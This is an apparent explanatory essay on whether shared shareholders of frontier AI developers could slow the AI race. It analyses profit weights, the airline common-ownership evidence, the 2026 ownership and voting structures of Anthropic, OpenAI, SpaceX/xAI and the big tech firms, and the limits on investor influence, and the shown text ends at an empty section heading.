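# Can common ownership slow the AI race when some developers are private and others are Chinese?

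## What is common ownership, and why might it slow an AI race?

Common ownership means that the same investor holds shares in two or more competing firms. It is ordinary in modern stock markets, where large fund managers buy shares in almost every listed company on their clients' behalf. Economists have argued since the 1980s that it could soften competition, because a firm has less reason to compete hard when its shareholders also own shares in its competitors. The few frontier AI developers, meaning companies that build models at or near the best existing level, are racing one another, and some of their leaders have publicly warned that the technology could be dangerous. If their shareholders would do better from a slower race, common ownership might slow it without legislation.

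Warren Buffett's company Berkshire Hathaway, for example, bought major stakes in each of the four largest American airlines (Azar, Schmalz and Tecu 2017, *Anti-Competitive Effects of Common Ownership*). Its return then depended on what the four earned together, so a fare war among them would have cost it money whichever airline came out ahead.

A strategic stake differs from common ownership in that the shares in a developer belong to a company that also supplies it, sells its products or competes with it. Vipra and Korinek (2023) recorded an early example in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*. Alphabet, the parent of Google, had invested significant money in Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, while Google's own AI unit was building rival models. Alphabet has its own business to protect, so its interest in how fast Anthropic moves is more complicated than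 a fund's. The two arrangements can overlap. A pension fund with shares in both Alphabet and Anthropic is a common owner of two competitors, one of which holds a strategic stake in the other.

### Why a shared owner might prefer a slower race

A lab that develops AI faster gains in two ways. Some of the gain is new money, because its better model starts earning sooner. The rest is business that would otherwise have gone to rivals, which economists call business stealing.

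Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, builds a model that shows how the second kind works. Three labs compete for a commercial prize of fixed size, and when they are level each has a one-in-three chance of winning it. Give one lab a year's head start and its chance rises to 55%. The extra 22 percentage points come entirely from the other two, which lose about 11 points each. (Gan fitted the model to an assumed racing speed, so the figures illustrate the mechanism and are not estimates of any real lab's prospects.)

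An investor with equal stakes in all three labs has the same expected winnings as before, because the head start moves some chance of winning from two of its holdings to the third. Someone who owned only the leading lab would pay for that year's head start, but the investor in all three would pay only for what it adds to the labs' combined value.

The risk of catastrophe gives common owners another reason to favour a slower pace. In Gan's model, a catastrophe at any lab wipes out the commercial value of every lab, but a lab deciding alone considers only its own loss. An investor in all three labs would consider the losses of all three. In the model, development is far slower when a single decision-maker sets one pace for all the labs to maximise their total payoff than when each lab sets its own.

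Gan's model contains labs but no shareholders, so the step from joint profit to common ownership is an inference, though a natural one. Common ownership leaves the number of companies unchanged but reduces the number of separate interests behind them, which makes it a partial substitute for a merger. Other work on AI races also suggests that fewer separate interests could ease the race. *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, from the University of Chicago, describes a model by Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn in which firms split their resources between speed and safety, and each puts a larger share into speed as more firms enter. Their paper, *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (2026), includes consolidation among the policies that can improve welfare in some environments. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell,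 Brundage and Hadfield (2019) listed conditions under which competing labs could cooperate on safety, including a large shared gain from cooperating and little to win by defecting. A common owner meets both almost by definition, at least for its own returns.

The pace that suits a shared owner may not suit everyone else. The joint payoff in Gan's model leaves out consumers and anyone harmed outside the labs, so even a perfectly coordinated industry could move too fast or too slowly for the public. But *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) shows that competition can lead to premature deployment even when joint-profit incentives match society's. In those cases, a common owner with real influence would be an improvement.

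All of this depends on managers acting in the shared owner's interest. Investors can influence them by talking to executives, voting on directors and shaping executive pay. Azar and colleagues add that shared owners may not need to ask for anything, because managers may settle for an easier life and healthy margins if nobody presses them to compete harder. That might happen at an airline, but it is much less likely at an AI lab whose founders already want to race.

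### The profit weight

Economists put the whole argument into one number, the profit weight, written here as w. It measures how much a firm's managers count one dollar of a rival's profit against one dollar of their own. At w = 0 the firms are full rivals, and at w = 1 they behave as one firm. The usual formula goes back to Salop and O'Brien (2000), in *Competitive Effects of Partial Ownership*, who separated an owner's financial interest in a firm from the owner's control over it. For the weight that firm i puts on its rival j:

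w = [sum over owners of (control weight in i × profit share in j)] ÷ [sum over owners of (control weight in i × profit share in i)]

The control weight is how much say an owner has over firm i's decisions, and the profit share is the fraction of a firm's profit that the owner receives. The numerator is therefore the value of a dollar of the rival's profit to the people who run firm i, with each owner weighted by their say. The denominator is the value to them of a dollar of firm i's own profit. The ratio is how many dollars of its own profit firm i treats as equal to one dollar of the rival's.

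If the leading lab in the three-lab example puts a weight of w = 0.5 on each rival, its managers subtract half of the 22 points the rivals lose from the 22 points their own lab gains. The head start is then worth 11 points to them, so they will spend less to get it. At w = 1, it is worth only the new money it brings in.

The value of w depends heavily on who else owns shares in the lab. The table gives some invented cases for a lab L and its rival M, using the common assumption that control is proportional to votes. In each case, one investor holds 10% of L, and no other owner of L has a stake in M.

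| The investor's stake in M | The rest of L's ownership | L's weight on M |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | Thousands of tiny shareholders | About 1 |
| 10% | Thousands of tiny shareholders, but the investor's own shares in L are non-voting | 0 |
| 10% | A founder with 60%, tiny shareholders with the rest | About 0.03 |
| 30% | Thousands of tiny shareholders | About 3 |

A 10% holding can produce a weight of about 1 because the formula multiplies each owner's control by the same owner's profit share. For a tiny shareholder, both numbers are tiny, so their product is negligible. Even thousands of these shareholders together add almost nothing, and the one large investor's preferences decide the result. If a founder holds 60%, the founder's preferences decide it instead. In the last case, the investor earns three times as much from a dollar of M's profit as from a dollar of L's, so L's managers, if they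 served that investor, would give up some of L's profit to raise M's.

The weights two firms place on each other can also differ. *Cross-Border Ownership and Input Access* (2026), a study of the lithium supply chain, gives an example in which two investors each own half of one refiner, and one of them also owns all of a competing refiner. The jointly owned refiner places a weight of 1 on its competitor, but the competitor places a weight of only one half on the jointly owned refiner. Applied to AI, this means that one lab might hold back to benefit another lab that does not hold back as much in return.

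How reliable these results are depends on the control weights, which nobody observes. If control is assumed to be proportional to votes, an owner with 51% of the votes gets only 51% of the control, despite being able to outvote everyone else. Azar and Vives (2025), in *Revisiting the Anticompetitive Effects of Common Ownership*, instead use a voting-power index, which measures how often an owner's votes would decide an election. With that index, the founder in the table has complete control and w falls from 0.03 to zero. Daniel O'Brien, co-author of the original formula, is wary of how others have applied it, and in *The Competitive Effects of Common Ownership* (2019) he calls the state of knowledge about how ownership translates into control "unsettled".

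### The dispute over airlines

Even among listed firms, where large funds hold votes, economists disagree about whether common ownership softens competition. *Anticompetitive Effects of Common Ownership* (José Azar, Martin Schmalz and Isabel Tecu, *Journal of Finance*, 2018), the best-known evidence that it does, found that airfares on a route tend to rise when common ownership among the airlines serving it rises. The working-paper version estimated that fares on the average route were roughly 3% to 7% higher than they would be under separate ownership.

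The main critics, Dennis, Schenone and Gerardi (2022), argue in *Revisiting the Effect of Common Ownership on Pricing in the Airline Industry* that the link between common ownership and fares comes from airlines' market shares, which are built into the measure of common ownership, and has little to do with who owns the airlines. The link survived when they replaced the real ownership data with placebo data, but disappeared when they kept the real ownership data and replaced the market shares. O'Brien criticizes the empirical work more broadly as "not well tethered to economic theory".

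The original team, Azar, Schmalz and Tecu, answered the placebo test in *A Refutation of "Common Ownership Does Not Have Anti-Competitive Effects"* (2022). When an airline left a route, the critics had set its share to zero without scaling up the others, so a route that went from two equal carriers to one had shares adding up to 50%. The placebo was supposed to stay fixed, but this error made it move with the number of carriers. After the team corrected it, changes in ownership predicted fares more strongly than in the original study. Their criticism of the placebo seems fair, but correcting it does not by itself answer another of the critics' findings, that the link weakens a good deal under different assumptions about how investors exert control and about what shareholders still own or control in a bankrupt airline.

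Azar, who co-wrote the original airline study, and Vives separated ownership links within the airline industry from links between airlines and the rest of the economy. Fares rose with the links inside the industry and fell with the links outside it, and common ownership by the three giant index managers, BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, was associated with lower fares overall. Their explanation is that an investor who owns everything gains when one industry expands, because cheap flights help the other businesses in the portfolio. This complicates the argument for AI, because an index fund could easily welcome fast progress at the labs for the same reason. It also owns the banks, retailers and drug companies that would use the models. But the fund would also bear more of the losses from an AI catastrophe than any single lab would. The airline data cannot settle which effect would be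 stronger, and they concern ticket prices rather than decisions about how quickly to develop a new technology.

### Two ways the brake could fail

Even if the optimists are right about airlines, common ownership could fail to slow an AI race because the shared owners have no influence over the leading labs. Airlines are listed companies with large funds among their biggest shareholders, and the formula gives high weights in that setting. AI developers may look more like the table's middle rows, where a founder keeps control or investors hold non-voting shares that carry a claim on profits but ordinarily no vote. The same funds could then own a large part of every leading lab and w would still be close to zero.

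The other danger is an outside rival, a competing developer in which the shared investors have no stake, or none that gives them influence. Chinese developers are the obvious candidates. The rival's managers have no reason to spare the commonly owned labs, and might even speed up when those labs ease off. Azar and colleagues note that in theory the arrival of an independent airline makes competition on a route more aggressive. An outside rival also changes what the shared owner wants. If the investor in the three-lab example owns only two of the labs and one of them gains a year's head start, about 11 of the 22 points still come from the investor's other lab and cancel out. The remaining 11 come from the lab the investor does not own and are a pure gain, so even an owner with full control would want some of the race to continue.

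## Who owns the leading American developers?

Six of the seven American companies with the most at stake in the AI race now trade on the stock market. SpaceX, the rocket company that contains the AI developer xAI, listed in June 2026, and Anthropic followed in November. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, is the only one still private. Index funds, which buy the shares in their index, will therefore soon own part of almost every leading American lab. For now, the largest overlapping stakes belong to Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which all sell computing power to the labs they partly own and offer AI models of their own.

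The table shows the position in December 2026. A "≈" marks an estimate calculated from published valuations.

| Company | Status | Largest known holders | Holders that also own part of another company in the table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Listed since November 2026 | Amazon 14.6%; Google 13.4% | Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia |
| OpenAI | Private | Microsoft ≈23%; OpenAI Foundation ≈21%; Amazon ≈6%; SoftBank and Nvidia ≈3.6% each from one 2026 deal | Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia |
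| SpaceX (contains xAI) | Listed since June 2026 | Elon Musk, about 82% of votes and ≈35% or more of the shares; Google about 5% | Google |
| Alphabet | Listed | Index managers; founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin | Index managers |
| Meta | Listed | Index managers; founder Mark Zuckerberg | Index managers |
| Microsoft | Listed | Index managers | Index managers |
| Amazon | Listed | Index managers; founder Jeff Bezos | Index managers |

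Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon have been in the main stock indices for years. Vanguard and BlackRock, the two largest index managers, have each typically held about 5% to 10% of each company in recent years. Economists studied the same pattern of ownership in the airlines. Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI grew as private companies and have a much more unusual mix of shareholders.

### The corporate owners of Anthropic and OpenAI

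Anthropic's initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares on the stock market, was the largest on record. Anthropic (2026) reported that it raised about $93.5 billion from 1.13 billion shares at $83 each. Those shares make up about 8.5% of the company. Earlier investors sold 24 million of them, and Anthropic issued the rest.

Amazon is Anthropic's largest known shareholder, with 14.6%, and Google is next, with 13.4%. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO*, takes both figures from the company's final prospectus. Both companies' shares are non-voting. Amazon also holds convertible notes, which are debt it can exchange for shares, and converting all of them would raise its stake to 23.6%. But it can convert only while its stake is at or below 12%, and it chose not to waive that cap for the listing.

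Alongside Anthropic's public offering, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Micron and TSMC paid $26 billion for another 313 million non-voting shares. Google bought about $10 billion worth, so the other six together got about 1.5% of the company, on top of anything they already owned.

Under the terms in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), these non-voting shares generally become ordinary voting shares when the holder sells them to an unaffiliated buyer. If Amazon or Google sold a large part of its stake on the market, ordinary funds would probably acquire much of it, along with the votes.

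OpenAI does not publish a regular list of its shareholders, but its announcements allow rough estimates of their stakes. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI completes for-profit restructuring and grants Microsoft a 27% stake*, put the value of Microsoft's stake at about $135 billion in October 2025. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026) announced $110 billion of new investment: $50 billion from Amazon and $30 billion each from Nvidia and the Japanese investment group SoftBank. The deal valued OpenAI at $730 billion before the new money, and so at $840 billion after it. If all the money arrived on those terms, Amazon bought about 6% of OpenAI, and Nvidia and SoftBank about 3.6% each. SoftBank already had shares from earlier rounds, so its total is higher.

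OpenAI also announced that the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company, now held a stake worth over $180 billion, about 21% of the company. Issuing new shares dilutes every owner who does not buy any, so the February deal alone would have cut Microsoft's 27% to about 23%. Later fundraising has probably reduced these percentages slightly further.

Amazon owns sizeable stakes in both OpenAI and Anthropic, and Microsoft and Nvidia also own shares in both. *Silicon Valley's big money is about to get a lot bigger*, a September 2026 New York Times article carried by the Philadelphia Inquirer, lists Google as a shareholder in both too. But OpenAI did not name Google among its investors in February, and the table leaves it out.

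### How Google came to own part of xAI

SpaceX acquired xAI, Elon Musk's AI company and the maker of the Grok models, on 2 February 2026. It paid entirely in its own shares, in a deal that valued xAI at about $250 billion and SpaceX at $1 trillion, according to The Next Web (2026). At those values, xAI's shareholders received about a fifth of the merged company. SpaceX then went public, pricing 556 million shares at $135 each, with trading to begin on 12 June (SpaceX, *Space Exploration Technologies Corp. Announces Pricing of Initial Public Offering*, 2026). The offering raised $75 billion but sold only about 4% of the company to the public.

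According to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed shortly before the listing, Musk has about 82% of the votes, nearly all of them through a class of shares that carries ten votes each. His share of the profits is smaller. The same figures imply that he owns at least 35% of the shares. He would own 35% if everyone else's shares carried one vote each, and more if other people also hold some ten-vote shares.

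Google had invested in SpaceX years earlier, when SpaceX was a rocket and satellite business. After SpaceX went public, Google disclosed that it still held about 5% of the company (Mullick, 2026, *Google now owns 5% of SpaceX after historic IPO*). Google cannot yet sell most of these shares because they are locked up (Dina, 2026, *Google reveals it holds $94.1bn in SpaceX shares*).

Google's parent, Alphabet, owns part of xAI through its stake in SpaceX, because xAI is now inside SpaceX and has no separate shareholders. Alphabet's share of any profit that Grok adds to SpaceX is about 5%. This interest in xAI was unplanned, since Google invested in SpaceX before Musk merged xAI into it. Most of the stake's value probably still comes from rockets and satellites. If xAI makes up the same fifth of SpaceX's value as it did at the merger, it accounts for about $19 billion of the $94 billion stake.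 Google's stake in Anthropic was worth about $147 billion at the IPO price, so Anthropic's success matters far more to Alphabet than Grok's.

### Why venture firms now back direct rivals

OpenAI and Anthropic also share many financial investors. Wired counted about 90 in June 2026, according to NDTV, or about 42% of OpenAI's investors and almost a third of Anthropic's. The New York Times counted at least 95 in September. Both counts rely on PitchBook, which tracks private investment, so the second adds little independent support to the first. Both may be too low because private deals are hard to trace.

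Investors in both OpenAI and Anthropic include prominent firms such as Sequoia Capital, Founders Fund and Coatue Management. Many of these shared investors had also put money into xAI, and its merger with SpaceX would have turned those holdings into SpaceX shares. A few firms have backed only one of the two developers, with Khosla Ventures and Thrive Capital choosing OpenAI and Menlo Ventures and General Catalyst choosing Anthropic.

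This would have been strange a decade ago. Venture capital firms, which invest in young companies, traditionally picked one company in each new field, took a large stake, put a partner on the board and gave advice. When Facebook listed in 2012, the venture firm Accel owned 11.4% of it and had a partner on its board. Benchmark owned 11% of Uber and also had a board seat. Directors learn a company's plans long before the public does, so a firm with directors at two competitors would know the secrets of both. Investors considered that a conflict of interest, and founders had good reason to object.

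The cost of building AI undermined this custom. Anthropic has raised more than $130 billion from roughly 300 investors, and OpenAI more than $180 billion from roughly 230. By comparison, Facebook raised $2.4 billion before it listed. Very few venture firms could afford 11% of a company that needs so much money. In 2024, Menlo Ventures had to pool money from many smaller investors into a $750 million vehicle to buy more of Anthropic, and Thrive Capital did something similar to invest in OpenAI.

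Venture funds have also grown much larger, and companies stay private for longer, so venture firms have more money to invest and more time to invest it. Investors didn't want to miss the winner, either. More than 20 venture firms turned Anthropic down in its early days, and some of its first money came from people in effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence to decide how to do the most good. By the time Anthropic looked like a serious competitor, investors who wanted a share of it often already had money in OpenAI.

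Sound Ventures, an early shared investor run by the talent manager Guy Oseary, had already invested in OpenAI when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, came to pitch. It asked permission, and invested in Anthropic after both Amodei and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed. Other shared investors did not need to ask in the same way. Almost 30 of the shared investors are private equity firms, hedge funds or wealth managers, which often invest in competing companies. PitchBook's lists also include some investors who bought their shares indirectly, from employees or earlier investors.

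Most of the shared holdings are probably tiny. In May 2026, Anthropic raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion, so investors in the round bought about 6.7% of the company. The announcement named 31 investors, and at least 13 of them also had stakes in OpenAI. If those 31 supplied all the money, they got about 0.2% each on average. Some will have bought more, and a few early backers may hold considerably more. But a typical shared investor has a much weaker position than Accel had at Facebook, and very few of them can have a seat on either board.

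The number of shared investors is therefore a poor guide to the profit weight, since tiny holdings barely affect it. Suppose 95 investors each held 0.2% of both labs, with one vote per share. Together they would own 19% of each lab, but they would count for about as much in the formula as one investor with 2% of each. Shared venture money is a weak source of financial pressure on managers, but it might soften competition in other ways, for example if investors passed information between labs or encouraged them to cooperate.

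### What a stock-market listing changes

A private company has a good deal of control over who owns its shares, which is why Sound Ventures could ask for permission. It loses that control when it lists, because anyone can then buy the shares, and an index fund has to buy them once they enter its index, whatever its managers think of the company or the price. Venture firms also tend to sell their shares or distribute them to their own investors in the years after a listing, while index funds keep theirs for as long as the company stays in the index. Over time, the overlap among the labs' owners should shift from venture firms towards the big fund managers.

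This has already begun with the Nasdaq-100, an index of 100 of the largest non-financial companies on the Nasdaq exchange. Newly listed companies used to wait months to join. MarketWatch's *Anthropic is getting fast-tracked into the Nasdaq-100* (2026) explains that some index providers relaxed their rules before SpaceX's listing, and Nasdaq now requires a wait of only 15 trading days. SpaceX joined this way earlier in the year, and Anthropic will join before trading opens on 21 December. Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon are long-standing members, so a fund that tracks the index will then own shares in every company in the table except OpenAI.

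More than 200 investment products, with over $800 billion in assets, track the Nasdaq-100, but they will own very little of Anthropic. Inquisitr's *Anthropic to join Nasdaq-100, with roughly $6 billion in fund buying expected* (2026) cites estimates that about $4.5 billion of the $6 billion will come from a single fund, Invesco QQQ. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites a higher JPMorgan forecast of more than $12 billion. Anthropic's market value was $1.58 trillion on 3 December, so the two estimates equal about 0.4% and 0.8% of the company.

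Far more money follows broader indices, so these will matter more for common ownership. A committee chooses the members of the S&P 500, and it has historically required new companies to have a year of trading and a record of profit. Total-market indices, which aim to cover nearly every listed American company, have usually added very large newcomers quickly. Vanguard and BlackRock run enormous funds that track both kinds of index, so they will probably become significant shareholders in SpaceX and Anthropic.

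That could take years, because index funds generally buy in proportion to the shares that are free to trade, and the two offerings released only about 4% of SpaceX and 8.5% of Anthropic. The funds' holdings should grow as founders, employees and early investors sell. Big American money managers have up to 45 days after each quarter ends to report their holdings, so the first full set of reports to include Anthropic is due in February 2027.

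The listings change less than they might seem to, because index managers already had an indirect claim on the labs. A manager that owns 7% of both Amazon and Alphabet has a claim on about 2% of Anthropic's value through those companies' stakes. That is more than twice what all the Nasdaq-100 funds together would buy even on JPMorgan's forecast. Similarly, owning 7% of both Microsoft and Amazon gives a claim on about 2% of OpenAI, which is not listed. A listing gives index funds direct ownership with votes, though the founders of both SpaceX and Anthropic can outvote them.

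OpenAI has been moving slowly towards a listing of its own. It filed confidentially on 8 June 2026, and The Straits Times' *OpenAI files for US IPO after Anthropic* (2026) mentioned a possible debut as early as September. But OpenAI warned that it "may be a while", because some of its plans would be easier to carry out as a private company. In November its president, Greg Brockman, said that the company expected to be ready in 2027 (Kitson, *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*, 2026). On 1 December, EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) put the listing in the first half of that year.

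OpenAI is still selling shares privately. In September it hoped to raise $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion, but investors showed less interest than it expected, and it lowered its targets to at most $20 billion at $1.25 trillion. By early November it had reportedly raised $11 billion at that valuation (Deutscher 2026, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*). If OpenAI lists in 2027 and chooses Nasdaq, as SpaceX and Anthropic did, the 15-day rule could make index funds part-owners of all seven companies within weeks.

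## Can shared investors influence labs that founders control?

Shared investors could own a large part of all seven companies and still decide very little at five of them. Founders hold most of the votes at Anthropic, SpaceX, Meta and Alphabet, and a nonprofit chooses OpenAI's board. Only Microsoft and Amazon are like the airlines, with one vote per share and no owner close to a majority.

| Company | Who chooses the directors | What other shareholders can do |
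|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A trust chooses four of seven; the founders' votes decide the other three | Vote, but almost never change the result |
| OpenAI | The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, chooses all of them | Remove some directors by a two-thirds vote |
| SpaceX | Elon Musk | Vote, but not change the result |
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg, with over half of the votes and under 15% of the shares | Vote, but not change the result |
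| Alphabet | Larry Page and Sergey Brin, with just over half of the votes together | Vote, but not change the result if the two agree |
| Microsoft, Amazon | All shareholders | Elect and replace directors |

### Who decides at each lab

Seven of Anthropic's founders control most of its shareholder votes through a single share, held by a company they own together. The share carries 50.1% of the votes on general matters but no claim on profits. Issuing new stock cannot dilute it, according to Lichtenberg (2026), *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. The founders also own about 240 million ordinary shares each, together a little over a tenth of the company. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reports that the extra votes were meant to help insulate the founders from outside shareholder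 pressure. Anthropic warned in its filing that ordinary shareholders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter" put to a vote.

There are two exceptions. If the founders cannot form a majority among themselves, the special share's votes split in the same proportions as the public's votes. The share also disappears if fewer than three of the seven founders remain in the founders' company for 90 days. That may not happen for a long time, because the founders can name confidential, ranked successors, as Dina (2026) reports in *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic*.

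Even without the special share, ordinary shareholders would elect only three of Anthropic's seven directors. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has up to five trustees with no financial stake in the company, elects the other four. Existing trustees choose new ones (Zinner 2026, *Anthropic After the IPO*), so shareholders have no part in that either.

For one of the Trust's four seats, the board's nominating committee can reject the Trust's choice and put the matter to a vote of employees, according to *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网. If the employees sided with the founders, that seat and the founders' three would make a majority. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust.

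If the trustees had all the control, the profit-weight formula would divide by zero, because they receive none of Anthropic's profit. They might still want a slower pace for safety reasons, but that would not depend on who owned the shares. The extent of their power in practice is also unclear. In *Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?*, Stokel-Walker (2026) could not tell clearly from Anthropic's prospectus who has the final say on releasing a powerful but dangerous model.

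OpenAI has no controlling founder. The OpenAI Foundation, which owns about 21% of the company, appoints every director and can replace them at any time, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. A two-thirds shareholder vote can also remove directors, but shareholders other than the Foundation cannot remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months, according to the *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) by Not For Private Gain, a group critical of the restructuring.

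A two-thirds vote would be hard to reach. If each share carries one vote and the Foundation is opposed, the other shareholders would need about 84% of the remaining shares, which is impossible without Microsoft's 23%. Even if the vote succeeded, the Foundation would choose the replacements.

OpenAI has also agreed, in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), that its directors may consider only the company's mission when they deal with safety and security, and must ignore shareholders' financial interests. If an investor in several labs argued that delaying a dangerous model would protect the value of its whole portfolio, the directors could not take that into account. The investor could argue instead that the delay was safer, but someone who owned no shares could make the same argument.

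The Foundation has occasionally slowed OpenAI down. Its safety committee can halt a release, and the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that it had twice formally requested a delay. Not For Private Gain (2026) welcomed this but doubted that the committee had enough staff to oversee the company properly. Most Foundation directors also sit on the company's board. Stokel-Walker names two exceptions, Kolter and Paul Christiano, who joined in September 2026. The Foundation also receives extra shares if OpenAI's share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years, which gives it a financial reason to prefer speed.

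Musk is harder to remove than any of the other founders. He has most of SpaceX's votes, and his ten-vote shares alone elect a majority of the board (SpaceX, *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1*, 2026). The Council of Institutional Investors, which represents pension funds and other large investors, objected in a letter to the company that the ten-vote class would elect 51% of the directors as long as a single such share existed (CII, 2026). Only that class can remove Musk as chief executive or chairman. Fortune (2026) described another letter, in which the overseers of large funds noted that he could lose his job only by voting against himself.

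Zuckerberg, Page and Brin rely on extra votes per share in the same way. Alphabet also issues shares with no votes, and index funds own many of them. Large investors have fought these arrangements for years with little success. Lichtenberg cites Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida, who found that 15 of the 31 technology companies that listed in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock.

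### What founder control does to the profit weight

Suppose a fund owns 10% of lab A and 10% of lab B. A's founder owns 20% of A and none of B, and thousands of tiny shareholders own the rest of A. If control follows shares, the weight that A puts on B is:

w = (0.10 × 0.10) ÷ (0.10 × 0.10 + 0.20 × 0.20) = 0.01 ÷ (0.01 + 0.04) = 0.2

A's managers would value a dollar of B's profit at 20 cents of A's profit. If the founder has all the control instead, the fund's control weight is zero. The numerator is then 0 × 0.10 = 0 and the denominator is 1 × 0.20, so w = 0.

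More overlap among the outside investors does not raise w if the founder has all the control. With five such funds, each owning 10% of both labs, w is still zero, whereas it would rise to about 0.56 if control followed shares.

When a founder controls A, only the founder's own stake in B counts. A founder with 20% of A who bought 2% of B would have w = 0.02 ÷ 0.20 = 0.1. A founder with only 2% of A would reach the same w with 0.2% of B. This could eventually matter at Anthropic, whose founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares. As their stake in Anthropic shrinks, a fairly small holding in a rival would raise w by more.

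A founder's extra votes can greatly reduce shared investors' influence, as a rough calculation for Meta shows. It assumes that Zuckerberg has 60% of the votes and 14% of the shares, and that two index managers each own 7% of Meta and 7% of Alphabet. If control followed shares, Meta would put a weight of about 0.33 on Alphabet's profits, relative to its own. But Zuckerberg's extra votes leave each manager with only about 3% of the votes, which cuts the weight to about 0.05. The weight is zero on the voting-power index that Azar and Vives use, because Zuckerberg wins every vote. The same two managers would produce a weight near 1 at a company like Microsoft, where nobody else owns a large block. But the strongest models come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, not Microsoft.

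A founder who gives rivals' profits zero weight may still hold back for fear of a catastrophe. As Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing, however, the company will accept outside evaluators on its own but will slow down only if the whole industry does. He also notes that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it can't use AI to speed up its AI research. Investors with votes at every lab could in principle provide the coordination Anthropic is asking for, but the founders' voting arrangements deny them those votes.

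### Influence without votes

Investors can put pressure on a company in other ways, so the true weight may be above zero. In the example, the fund would need about a third of the say over lab A's decisions, with the founder keeping the rest, to bring w back to 0.2. If the fund had 5% of the say, w would be about 0.03.

OpenAI's crisis in November 2023 is the best evidence that investors without votes can sometimes influence who runs a lab. The board, which investors had no power to elect, fired Sam Altman on 17 November. Microsoft offered jobs to Altman and any employees who followed him, and the crisis put a planned sale of employees' shares at risk. Altman returned four days after he was fired, following a staff revolt and what Stokel-Walker calls "huge pressure from investors", and most of the directors who had fired him left.

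But the investors, like the staff, were pushing for business as usual. Investors who wanted a lab to slow down would probably have much less support inside it, since employees who own shares gain when the company grows. They would have some support, though. In July 2026, a group of AI employees that included Anthropic's Ben Mann wrote to the US government about pacing the development of frontier AI.

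#### Board seats

While Anthropic was private, investors with voting preferred stock, the kind that venture firms usually buy, elected one of its seven directors. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) identifies her as Yasmin Razavi, a partner at the venture firm Spark Capital. Under an earlier version of Anthropic's charter, a secret list of decisions needed the approval of either 61% of the directors or the investors' director. By September 2026 the charter no longer included this rule, although an unpublished agreement with investors may have kept some of her powers. Now that Anthropic has listed, her seat is filled by the general shareholder vote, which the founders control.

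An investor who owns part of two rival labs also has unusual difficulty getting a board seat at either. American antitrust law generally forbids one person from serving as a director of two competing corporations. Founders also dislike giving a board seat to a rival's investor, for the same reasons that venture firms once backed only one company per field. Reid Hoffman, an early backer of OpenAI, left its board in 2023 to avoid conflicts with his other AI investments. Microsoft gave up its non-voting observer seat on OpenAI's board in 2024, when regulators were examining the relationship between the two companies.

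#### Information, and OpenAI's list of rivals

Private investors can also negotiate for regular access to a company's accounts and plans. A lab that is willing to slow down has to know whether its rivals are slowing down too, and an investor with good information about both could tell it.

OpenAI tried to prevent this in 2024. The Financial Times reported that while raising $6.6 billion that autumn, OpenAI asked investors not to back five rivals: Anthropic, xAI, Safe Superintelligence, Perplexity and Glean. Altman later described a narrower rule in a sworn statement in the Musk lawsuit. Investors with continuing access to OpenAI's confidential information would lose that access if they made non-passive investments in its competitors.

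The request failed as a ban on funding rivals. Microsoft and Nvidia took part in the 2024 round and now own shares in Anthropic, as do dozens of OpenAI's financial investors. The narrower rule may have worked better. It lets investors own part of both labs but denies them the inside information that would make the overlap useful for coordination. A stock-market listing has a similar effect, because American securities rules generally stop a listed company from giving important news to favoured investors before everyone else, unless those investors agree to keep it confidential.

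#### The need for fresh money

A private lab that needs billions of dollars every few months should in theory have to listen to its investors. An investor can ask for conditions before paying, and a large enough one might ask for a slower release schedule. But investors in a popular lab are easy to replace. Anthropic's May 2026 round had at least 31 of them, and if a single fund had refused to pay, another would probably have taken its place, so the shared investors would have had to refuse together to influence the lab.

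Investors came closer to a collective refusal when OpenAI raised money in the autumn of 2026. They balked at its valuation, and it had to lower both the valuation and its fundraising target. This may have slowed OpenAI a little by leaving it less money for chips. But investors with no stake in rival labs would have had the same reason to balk, so the episode is weak evidence about the effect of common ownership.

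Anthropic now has much less need to please investors. Mowshowitz puts its cash in October 2026 at $131 billion, and Zinner reports that it expects to keep about $117 billion of what it raised in November. Together, these sums are more than three times the roughly $70.7 billion of contractual commitments due in the year from the end of September, before counting any revenue. Its total commitments are roughly $900 billion over a longer period, so it may well need investors again. It could then sell shares to the public or borrow, neither of which requires giving a venture firm a board seat.

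Private investors therefore probably had somewhat more say, but not much more, than the shareholders of a listed, cash-rich Anthropic will have. When Anthropic most needed money, investors elected one director in seven. Suppliers who are also shareholders have stronger contractual rights, which don't depend on votes.

#### Pay and the threat to sell

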